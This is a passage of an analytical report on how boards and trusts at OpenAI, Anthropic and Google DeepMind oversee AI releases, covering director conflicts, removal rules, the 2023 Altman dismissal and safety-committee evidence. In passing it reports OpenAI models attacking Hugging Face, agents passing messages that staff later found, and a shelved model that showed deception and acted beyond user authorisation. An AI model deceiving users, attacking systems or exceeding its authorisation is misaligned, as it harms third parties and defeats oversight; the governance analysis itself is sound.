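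The same month that Altman joined the committee, Helen Toner said on *The TED AI Show* that he had not told the old board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund. She said he had meanwhile presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI described his ownership as a temporary arrangement that gave him no financial interest, and Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund, took control of it in 2024. Even if OpenAI's account is right, directors needed to know about the arrangement to judge for themselves whether it mattered.

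Many of OpenAI's current directors have outside business interests that touch the company. Not For Private Gain listed the nonprofit's ten directors in September 2026, just before Paul Christiano joined, and found that six had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy.
- Bret Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
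- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, both of which are OpenAI customers.

These ties do not all matter equally. A month's delay to a new model would hardly hurt BNY, and a bank's chief executive has good reason to worry about a model that can hack into banks. Large stakes in suppliers are more troubling. *OpenAI Report Card*, citing evidence from *Musk v. Altman*, claims that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras while Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, owned shares in it. The campaign also puts Altman's stake in Helion at about $1.7 billion and notes that OpenAI has been negotiating to buy power from it.

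Owning such a stake does not show that anyone broke the rules. Section 144 works well for the Cerebras contract because disinterested directors could approve it once they knew who owned what. It works much less well for a model launch, even though a popular new model could increase OpenAI's demand for chips and electricity and so raise the value of the same shares.

Paragraph 15 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires most of the directors of OpenAI's business to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. But the board itself decides whether its members meet that standard.

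Whether most directors are independent depends heavily on how strictly the board defines independence. Nine of the ten directors on Not For Private Gain's list also sit on the business's board, including all six with commercial ties. If any such tie disqualified a director, only three of the nine would be independent. If only employment did, eight would be, because Altman is the only manager among them. The coalition accepts that OpenAI has an independent majority under the narrower definition, and has asked the company to disclose which directors it counts as independent and why.

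Paragraph 16 requires OpenAI to have strong conflict-of-interest policies. It also requires the business to have three committees made up entirely of independent directors: one for audit and risk, one for pay, and one for nominations and governance. In September, the coalition found no public confirmation that these committees existed, and OpenAI had not published the details of its conflicts policy, so outsiders cannot tell whether a director with a stake in a supplier has to leave a discussion about releasing a model.

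### The same people on two boards

*OpenAI Report Card* counted nine shared directors in November 2026, out of eleven on the nonprofit's board. This matches Not For Private Gain's earlier list with Christiano added. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of a coalition critical of the restructuring, says she sees "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the arrangement. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

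In theory, the two roles should rarely conflict on safety, because the business's charter also puts the mission first in such decisions. They can conflict over whether something is a safety issue, and whenever the two organisations negotiate with each other, as they would over staff for the safety committee.

The advantage of overlap is that the nonprofit's directors know what the business is doing. A completely separate board might learn only what the business chose to tell it. Paragraph 10 of the memorandum bars the Safety and Security Committee's chair, Zico Kolter, from the business's board but lets him attend its meetings, an attempt to keep some of that advantage.

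Paragraph 14 required OpenAI to have, within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director who served only on the nonprofit's board. Its reference to a "current" nonprofit director could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. In that case, appointing a newcomer would not be enough, and an existing director would have to give up their seat on the business's board. The more natural reading is that OpenAI needed two such directors by the deadline, including Kolter, which is how the Delaware Department of Justice worded its own condition. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, met the requirement.

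Two directors out of eleven can raise objections, but they need four more votes to win on the nonprofit's board. They need only one more vote on the safety committee, where they hold two of the five seats, assuming its other members have not changed since 2024.

Paragraph 21 requires annual training for directors who sit on both boards, covering the duties they owe to each. The business's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. The training may help directors notice a conflict, but they still serve on both boards afterward. Not For Private Gain includes a request for OpenAI to report how these directors have handled actual conflicts and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. Separate lawyers would probably be more useful than training, because they could advise the nonprofit when its interests differ from the business's.

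### Paul Christiano's two roles

Christiano joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026 and attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates advanced AI models.

A footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement states that, in his work as a government adviser, he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The announcement does not mention any matter from which he will recuse himself at OpenAI.

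The ban on all evaluations is sensible, because a bad result for a rival's model could help OpenAI. But CAISI loses one of its most experienced people on the work he knows best. Christiano may also have learned confidential information about rivals' models at CAISI, which he could not properly share with OpenAI's committee even if it would help the committee judge a risk.

### Anthropic's disinterested trustees

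Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, is designed to have five financially disinterested trustees. The trustees do not decide on releases, and the directors they elect can own shares. The trustees' lack of a financial interest therefore affects a launch only through their choice of directors.

The trustees could lack independence even though they hold no shares. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told him that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Frazier called relying on five people for such important decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

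The founders' influence should fade, since Anthropic announced in 2023 that existing trustees would elect new ones. But the pool of suitable people is small. Christiano, one of the first trustees, left in 2024 to join the government institute that later became CAISI. Within three years, he had held oversight roles at two competing developers and in the agency that tests their models.

The Trust is more cleanly separated from the company's profits than OpenAI's arrangement is, but its members are less directly involved in decisions. Kolter and Christiano can read test results and vote to delay a launch, while Anthropic's trustees have to rely on the directors they elected to do so.

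### Independence or expertise

The best argument for keeping insiders involved is that they know things outsiders would take months to learn. An engineer who has trained several models may notice that a test score is suspiciously low, while an independent director with a background in banking probably won't. Insiders may also care more about safety than outsiders. Before the attack on Hugging Face, the warnings to OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring came from employees.

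Research on ordinary companies gives this argument some support. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), studied American companies that had to add outside directors under new rules. Performance improved where information about the company was easy to obtain and worsened where it was hard to obtain. The study measured financial performance rather than safety, but information about an unreleased AI model is among the hardest for an outsider to obtain.

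Insiders, though, have often spent a year building the model, their colleagues are waiting for the launch, and much of their wealth may depend on it. They can sincerely convince themselves that an ambiguous result is reassuring. Expertise may make this worse, because an expert is better at finding reasons to dismiss a bad result.

A former insider with no remaining stake can offer some expertise and some independence. When Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment research, joined the board, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also wrote that his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify. OpenAI is unlikely to have expected him to approve everything put to the board.

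Such people are scarce, and many of them still own shares in a developer or have close friends at one. If Larkmoor excluded everyone with such a connection, its committee might not be able to understand the tests. It could reasonably accept someone who had left a job at a developer at least two years earlier and sold or given away their shares, provided the other two members had never worked in the industry. Larkmoor's engineers would still attend to explain the results and argue for a launch, but leave before the committee voted.

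## Who can enforce or overturn a board's decision

Larkmoor's board has refused a full launch of L5, and the chief executive still wants one. He can't overrule the board, but he may be able to change who sits on it, rewrite the documents that give it a vote, or persuade staff and investors to press it until it gives way. The refusal therefore depends on the people who hold those powers continuing to accept it.

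### Replacing the directors

Suppose Larkmoor's two founders hold 55% of the votes through shares with extra voting rights. If the company is British, section 168 of the Companies Act lets shareholders remove any director by a simple majority, without giving a reason and whatever the director's contract provides.

The procedure gives the directors some time. Shareholders must give 28 days' notice of the resolution and vote at a meeting, where the director can speak. If the board won't call a meeting, holders of 5% of the voting capital can demand one, but the directors then have 21 days to call it and can set the date up to 28 days later. This can delay the vote by seven weeks, so a launch due in three weeks could go ahead first.

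The founders could pack the board sooner. Under the British model articles, a simple majority of shareholders can appoint any number of new directors. In a private company, they can do this in writing without a meeting. Three new directors who sided with the founders would turn the four-to-two refusal of L5 into a five-to-four approval. If they counted as independent, they could also help rewrite the safety committee's terms. Larkmoor's articles should therefore cap the size of the board.

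Shareholders can remove directors faster in Delaware. Section 141(k) of the state's corporation statute lets a majority of the voting shares remove directors with or without cause. Unless the charter forbids it, section 228 lets the same majority act by signing a written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. The founders could replace all three independent directors and launch the next day.

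Section 141(k) has two useful exceptions. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can normally remove them only for cause, such as serious misconduct. If one class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Larkmoor could create a class of shares that elects its independent directors and issue those shares to a charity or trust.

A British company can get a similar result through weighted votes. In *Bushell v Faith* (1970), two sisters tried to remove their brother from the board of a family company. Each of the three owned a third of the shares, but the articles tripled a director's votes on any resolution to remove him, so the brother won by 300 votes to 200. The House of Lords upheld the clause. Larkmoor's articles could give a trust's share extra votes on any resolution to remove an independent director.

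### Rewriting the documents

Protecting the directors does little good if shareholders can delete the rule that refers launches to them. Section 21 of the Companies Act lets shareholders amend a British company's articles by special resolution, which needs 75% of the votes. The founders have 55%, so they would need some of the investors' votes to delete the rule.

Section 22 lets a company make some articles harder to change than that, which lawyers call entrenchment. Larkmoor could require a 90% vote or the consent of a named charity to amend the reserved-matters clause. The section also requires an existing company to get every shareholder's agreement before adding such a provision, but the government has never brought that rule into force. A court, or the shareholders if they all agree, can still change an entrenched article.

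Entrenchment does not remove the shareholders' power to dismiss directors under section 168. If Larkmoor entrenches its list of reserved matters but leaves the independents easy to remove, the founders can comply with the list by replacing the independents and asking a friendlier board for approval. The company needs to entrench the list and also make the independents harder to remove.

In Delaware, the board must propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, so a board that objects can block the change until its members are replaced. The charter can require a larger vote than the usual majority, and shareholders then need the same larger vote to remove that requirement. A class of shares also votes separately on an amendment that would harm its special rights.

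### Who can sue, and who would want to

If the chief executive launches L5 against the board's decision, he has wronged the company, so the claim belongs to the company. The board normally decides whether to bring it. If the board does nothing, a shareholder may be able to bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company, not to the shareholder.

In Britain any shareholder can start such a claim, even one who bought shares after the breach, but needs the court's permission to continue it. The court must refuse if the shareholders have validly forgiven the breach, or if a director trying to promote the company's success would not pursue the claim. The wrongdoer's own votes do not count when shareholders vote on whether to forgive the breach.

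Delaware requires the shareholder to have owned shares when the breach happened and to keep them throughout the case. The shareholder must also ask the board to sue first, or show that asking would be futile because at least half the directors could not judge the claim impartially. Larkmoor has seven directors, so the shareholder would have to show this for four of them. The two founders are easy to disqualify, but the investor appointees may have gained from the launch only in the same way as every other shareholder, which Delaware courts don't treat as a conflict. The claim could therefore fail before anyone examined the launch.

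These rules depend on somebody wanting to sue, and an unlisted company may have nobody who does. At Larkmoor, the founders would be suing themselves. The investment funds may have made money from the launch and want a place in the next funding round. Employees could lose their jobs, and they often hold options rather than shares, which don't entitle them to bring a derivative suit. Patients at the hospital own no shares, so they can't bring one either. If the launch made a profit and hurt nobody, the company also has no loss to recover, so the breach will probably never reach a court.

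A disaster can produce a claimant, as it did at Blue Bell, but by then three people were dead.

Larkmoor could arrange for a willing claimant in advance by giving a charity one share and a contractual right to approve launches above the cyber threshold. The charity could then go to court in its own name, without a derivative suit, and ask for an injunction before customers get access. It would need money for lawyers and somebody to tell it that a launch was coming.

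### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had about as much legal power as a board can have. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a commercial business. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the business but had no vote and no board seat.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had six directors. Sam Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chair of the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not work for the company. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors, who together formed a majority, dismissed Altman over a video call and removed Brockman from the board.

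The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, as Stokel-Walker recalls, and that this had hindered their work. They gave no other reason and no examples. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

By Sunday, Murati was trying to bring Altman back, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Within hours, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research team.

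On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Sutskever. The letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone, which made the threat credible. Many employees had also been about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and that sale looked doubtful without Altman.

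Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman did not get his board seat back at first, and he accepted an investigation. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board, a position it gave up in July 2024.

The directors reversed the dismissal themselves because they expected that they would otherwise be left in charge of a company with almost no employees. No court or shareholder overturned it.

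### What the review and the lawsuit added

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the directors had moved quickly and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. The directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

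According to the summary, the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Altman rejoined the board the day the summary came out.

Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board through the settlement that brought Altman back. Outsiders can't check the summary against the report. The finding about safety is also narrower than it may sound. Some of the old board's complaints concerned what it had heard about safety reviews, and directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

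Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, argued in *Musk v. Altman* that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. In his October 2025 deposition for the case, Sutskever testified that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He thought the process had been rushed because the directors were inexperienced. He also described talks just after the dismissal about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge.

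This evidence makes the dismissal look less like a sudden quarrel, since complaints from senior managers had been building for a long time. It also supports WilmerHale's criticism of how the directors handled the dismissal. Sutskever's memo relied partly on screenshots he had not checked, which would have been a weak basis for a public explanation.

Musk, a donor, had the money and motive to sue, which most charities' supporters lack, but in May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity, and the October 2025 restructuring stayed in place.

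### Was the board's power worthless?

The board had the legal power to make its decision, but OpenAI's staff and Microsoft, a supplier with no board votes, undid it in five days. Microsoft provided the computing power that OpenAI ran on, so it could offer employees somewhere to continue the same work. A better public explanation from the board would not have removed that option.

But the directors also made the decision unusually easy to reverse. They had no successor who supported it and no account of their reasons that they were willing to publish, and they didn't know what Microsoft would do. Toner later said on *The TED AI Show* that they kept the plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. That justifies their silence before the announcement, but it doesn't explain why employees were still waiting for an example on Monday.

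Better preparation would probably have helped but might not have been enough. Employees who stood to lose a valuable share sale had reason to sign the staff letter regardless of what the board had written. But some might have hesitated if they had read specific, checked complaints from senior colleagues, and Murati might have stayed neutral if the directors had secured her agreement first.

Dismissing a popular founder also disrupts a company far more than delaying a product, since staff keep their jobs, shares and boss after a delay. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee met no pushback when it formally asked for two delays. Nobody knows whether the committee would meet pushback if it asked for a six-month delay that cost billions.

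Larkmoor's directors should prepare for challenges to their decisions. They could agree on an interim chief executive, keep a statement of reasons ready to publish, and find out how easily the company's main cloud provider could cut off its service or hire its engineers.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorneys general

Since October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit has controlled the business through Class N shares. Under paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, only the nonprofit's board can appoint the business's directors. It can also remove them, but Not For Private Gain points out that this right is not exclusive. Someone else may therefore be able to remove a director who blocks a launch, although the nonprofit would choose the replacement.

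The nonprofit's board can also give up the Class N shares, which would end the nonprofit's consent rights. Most of its directors sit on the business's board too, so many of the people who could end those rights are people the rights are meant to restrain.

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, so the law relies on public officials to do it. For OpenAI, those officials are the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and negotiation before California agreed not to object to the restructuring.

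The memorandum gives Bonta several ways to monitor OpenAI. A committee of the nonprofit's directors must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the business must be available every quarter. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations. The 21 days' notice he gets before major changes also covers a cut in the rights of the Class N shares or a move out of California. The notice counts as filed only when it is complete, and he can hire experts to review the transaction at the nonprofit's expense.

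None of this gives Bonta a veto. If he objects, he has to persuade OpenAI or go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the memorandum requires disputes to be heard. Neither side can end the agreement alone. Bonta's earlier decision not to object was conditional on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts, so he may have grounds to reopen the matter if it left any out.

Paragraph 17 requires annual mission reports. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so in September 2026 Not For Private Gain expected the first report soon. There was no public sign of it by late November 2026, which left the public without a report to judge the company by. OpenAI could argue that the report is not yet late because "annually" means once in each calendar year.

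The meetings don't seem to have given Bonta the information he wanted about the Hugging Face attack. He opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

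The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies without an affiliated charity, so Bonta could probably have brought much the same claims against Anthropic or Google after a similar attack. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could bind the company regardless of what its board preferred.

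*OpenAI Report Card* notes that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look into Altman's business dealings before OpenAI lists its shares. Public enforcers can act without owning shares or showing that the company lost money. But they have other priorities, usually act after the harm has occurred, and can lose interest after an election brings in a new officeholder.

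### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides power over its board between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and its founders. It created the trust's special shares in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust's power to elect directors was to grow as set dates passed and the company reached set fundraising totals. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls this the company's main innovation on the ordinary public benefit corporation.

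The October 2026 prospectus describes five classes of shares. The table is based on accounts in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, NDTV Profit and thezvi's newsletter.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
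| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of issues | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders can therefore outvote every public shareholder on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

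If the trust's four directors voted to hold back a model over the founders' objections, the founders could not remove them without cause. Delaware's rule on directors elected by a class gives that power only to the trust. Larkmoor's independents have much weaker protection. However, by thezvi's account, one of the trust's four seats works differently from the others. If the trust lost effective control of that seat, it would have only three of the seven.

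The founders' other option is to change the trust's powers. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's charter from before the listing, which set two ways to do this. One needed separate approval from the founders' voting shares, half of the earliest preferred shares and 75% of the votes of the other voting preferred shares. The other needed 85% of all general votes, excluding the trust's own shares, so the trust could not use them to block a change.

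The listing replaced that structure. Stokel-Walker reports that changes now need substantial agreement from several parties, while thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If thezvi is right, Anthropic has given a legal vote to roughly the same kind of coalition that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, and employees would no longer have to threaten to resign to get their way.

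That may be less worrying than it sounds, because Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes will therefore have given up some of their own gains. But an employee who expects to give away a lot of money may still want the share price to rise.

The founders' control will eventually end. If fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains that Anthropic's directors will then serve staggered three-year terms. This will make a quick takeover of the board harder. The trust will gain power, although thezvi sees it as a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety in particular.

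Suppliers could also put pressure on the board without voting. According to thezvi, citing the prospectus, Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing, however much it uses. If the board delayed a major model for a year, Anthropic would still owe the money. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could afford to wait for a while.

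### What listing adds

Because Anthropic is listed, its directors have one protection that Larkmoor's lack. If a director of a listed American company resigns because of a disagreement over its operations or policies, the company must describe the disagreement publicly within four business days and file any letter the director wrote about it. A director who quit over a launch could therefore explain why publicly, whereas a duty of confidentiality might prevent a director of an unlisted company from doing so.

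It also creates claimants who are willing to sue. Investors who buy shares on the strength of a misleading prospectus can claim their own losses, and they can do so without the board first refusing to sue or a judge giving permission. Suppose Anthropic told investors that its board approved every high-risk release, and the share price collapsed when they learned this was false. Law firms would compete to represent those investors.

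Such claims cover false statements but not dangerous decisions. A company that never promises board approval can't mislead anyone about it. Anthropic's filing also contains about 94 pages of risk warnings, which will make it harder for investors to argue that they weren't warned.

Public shareholders have almost no power to change a board's decision. They can sell their shares, and a falling price may influence founders and staff whose wealth depends on it. That pressure seems more likely to speed up a launch than delay it.

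### Google DeepMind's bid for autonomy

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years trying to negotiate more independence, partly because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. One idea was a legal structure like those nonprofits use. Google refused, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks had ended. Two years later Google merged the laboratory with its own AI research team to form Google DeepMind.

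DeepMind could not have made itself independent of Google by writing better articles of association. A parent that owns all the shares can replace every director, and it can amend even an entrenched article because entrenchment does not prevent changes agreed by all shareholders. To be independent, DeepMind would have needed an outside body with its own shares or contractual rights, and Google would have had to consent to that.

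Google's parent, Alphabet, has controlling shareholders too, because its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes. Lévesque (2026) argues in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic all settle conflicts in favour of financial interests, despite their different structures. Her argument is strongest on incentives, since each company needs enormous sums to build its models. The structures still affect who could resist those interests. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust can choose directors who will refuse a launch, while Google can overrule Google DeepMind's managers if they refuse one.

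## What the record shows about effectiveness

OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust have real legal powers, but it is much harder to show that either has made an AI model safer. The public evidence on AI companies is one director's testimony, some company announcements that hardly mention directors, and scorecards that mostly grade documents. Researchers have studied banks and hospitals more carefully, but most of the studies compare organisations that chose their own board arrangements.

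### What would count as evidence

Suppose Larkmoor's directors have reviewed launches for two years, and an investor asks whether the reviews have done any good. The most direct evidence would be a decision the directors changed. Larkmoor can point to L5, which it released to 40 vetted customers although the chief executive had wanted a full launch. The example is convincing only because the board paper recorded what he wanted beforehand. Otherwise, managers could claim they had always planned a limited release.

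Whether oversight prevents harm matters more than whether it changes decisions, but major accidents are too rare to measure this by counting them. If good oversight halved a developer's yearly risk of a major accident from 2% to 1%, ten developers with good oversight would have about a 60% chance of going five years without one. Ten developers with poor oversight would still have a 36% chance. Five years without a major accident would therefore be very weak evidence of which kind of oversight the developers had.

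The speed of warnings is easier to measure, because a company can count the days between an employee noticing something odd and a director hearing about it. At OpenAI, 57 days passed between a team's discovery of the agents' messages and the company's disclosure that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when in that period a director first heard of the messages.

The number of launches a committee has refused is a poor measure of its effectiveness. If Larkmoor's committee approved all of the last 20 launches, managers may have fixed weak safeguards beforehand because they expected a refusal, or the members may have approved papers they had not read. Ten refusals could likewise mean that the committee is strict or that managers keep submitting unfinished work. An auditor could learn more by comparing the first draft of each safeguards report with the version the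 committee approved, and by checking whether members' questions led to any new tests.

Comparing companies with and without safety committees is also misleading. Cautious founders are more likely to create a committee, and their companies might have been safer anyway. Other companies create one after an accident, as Boeing did, so a simple comparison could make committees look harmful. A company will probably do better after an unusually bad year whatever its board does, so an improvement after it creates a committee may not be due to the committee.

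### The delays at OpenAI

The best evidence that a board committee has affected AI releases is Zico Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026, which Not For Private Gain cites from the trial transcript. He said that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had formally requested two delays, had caused others by asking for information, and had met no pushback.

Kolter was under oath, and his account was specific enough to check against documents. But he was describing his own committee's work in a trial where OpenAI was a defendant, so he had a reason to present it favorably.

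The testimony shows that the committee changed the release dates of some models, but not whether it made the models safer. OpenAI has not published the details of the delays or the number of reviews. Two formal requests in four reviews would suggest a demanding committee, while two in 40 might suggest that it usually accepts what managers send.

The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee's authority, or that it has never asked for anything expensive.

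Before Kolter testified, outsiders had even less evidence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien in November 2025 that OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general could be "a really big deal" or "just be the words on paper". The testimony makes it less likely that they are only words, at least for releases.

The 80 incidents that California cites against OpenAI may be an incomplete basis for judging the committee. The attorney general's office suspects that there are more, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

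The count of eighty incidents depends on how thoroughly the company looks for them. OpenAI's monitors now cover far more of its work than they did before the Hugging Face attack, so the count could rise even as the company becomes safer.

### Who decided the 2026 pauses

OpenAI made several expensive safety decisions in August and September 2026. If the SSC was responsible for them, they would be much stronger evidence that board oversight works than the two delays Kolter described.

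The first came on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest run. The company wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The post mentions neither the SSC nor the board, and attributes every decision to "we".

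Similarly, OpenAI announced on 1 September that it had restarted the large run on 28 August and believed Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It did not mention any committee approval, although its agreement with California gives the committee the right to approve safety decisions.

GPT-6.1 Astra was due out in October. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to internal tests that had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model and a tendency to go beyond what users had authorised, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

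| Decision in 2026 | Who announced or explained it | Role of the SSC or board |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Astra's development (7 August) | The company | Not disclosed |
| Pause some training for two weeks and hold the largest run (announced 18 August) | The company | Not disclosed |
| Restart the largest run (28 August) | The company | Not disclosed |
| Pause training and evaluation of the most capable models (September) | The company, and later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman | Not disclosed |
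| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | The head of safety systems | Not disclosed |

Managers probably made all five decisions, because managers announced and explained them and the Preparedness Framework gives such decisions to the chief executive or his delegate. OpenAI does mention the SSC when there is something to report, as in July, when it put the committee in charge of reviewing the Hugging Face incident.

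The lack of a public announcement is only weak evidence that the committee played no part, though, because the delays Kolter described weren't publicly announced either. The committee may have asked for one of the pauses, approved it, or heard about it afterwards. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing one sentence about the committee's role in each decision.

Even if managers withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra on their own, they may have done so because they expected the committee to refuse it. But the Hugging Face attack, public criticism and government pressure also gave them reasons to stop, and an outsider can't tell how much each factor contributed.

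The pauses show that managers will sometimes accept a large cost for safety. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI published an essay on 30 November that called the September pause a real competitive cost. They also complained that the company often makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. A director who wants another pause can now point out that OpenAI has survived several.

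OpenAI's new monitoring rules suggest how managers and directors might divide this work. According to Fortune (2026), staff get an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity, and must pause the run unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. No board could meet that fast, but directors could decide when work resumes, as Larkmoor's directors do after a breakout. Knowing who approved the restart on 28 August would therefore be more useful than knowing who ordered the pause before it.

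A company may also keep using a model internally after shelving its release. Jain said OpenAI sets a particularly high bar when it releases models to users, but this does not establish what bar GPT-6.1 Astra had to meet for internal work.

### The other developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not appear to have reported any case in which their directors blocked, delayed or withdrew a model on safety grounds. Anthropic's board must have voted on safety policy, since the company's 2025 rules required its approval for any change. Approving a policy is a real use of authority, but a board can also use that authority to approve a weaker policy.

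In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos (2026) call Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust "genuinely innovative" but criticise its secrecy, noting that its governing agreement is not public. They also point out that its trustees serve only one-year terms. Outsiders cannot tell whether a director elected by the trust has ever voted differently from the founders.

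Both writers sit on Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on its social networks. It is not a board of directors. It has issued more than 200 decisions, which bind Meta on whether a post stays up, and more than 300 recommendations. By its own count, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of the recommendations.

That record is far better than anything an AI safety committee has published, because critics can read the decisions and dispute them. The 75% is less impressive than it sounds because the members did the counting, "in part" is a broad category, and Meta may have favored recommendations that were easy to adopt. Restoring one deleted post also demands much less of a company than delaying a model for a month.

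### Ratings of AI companies' governance

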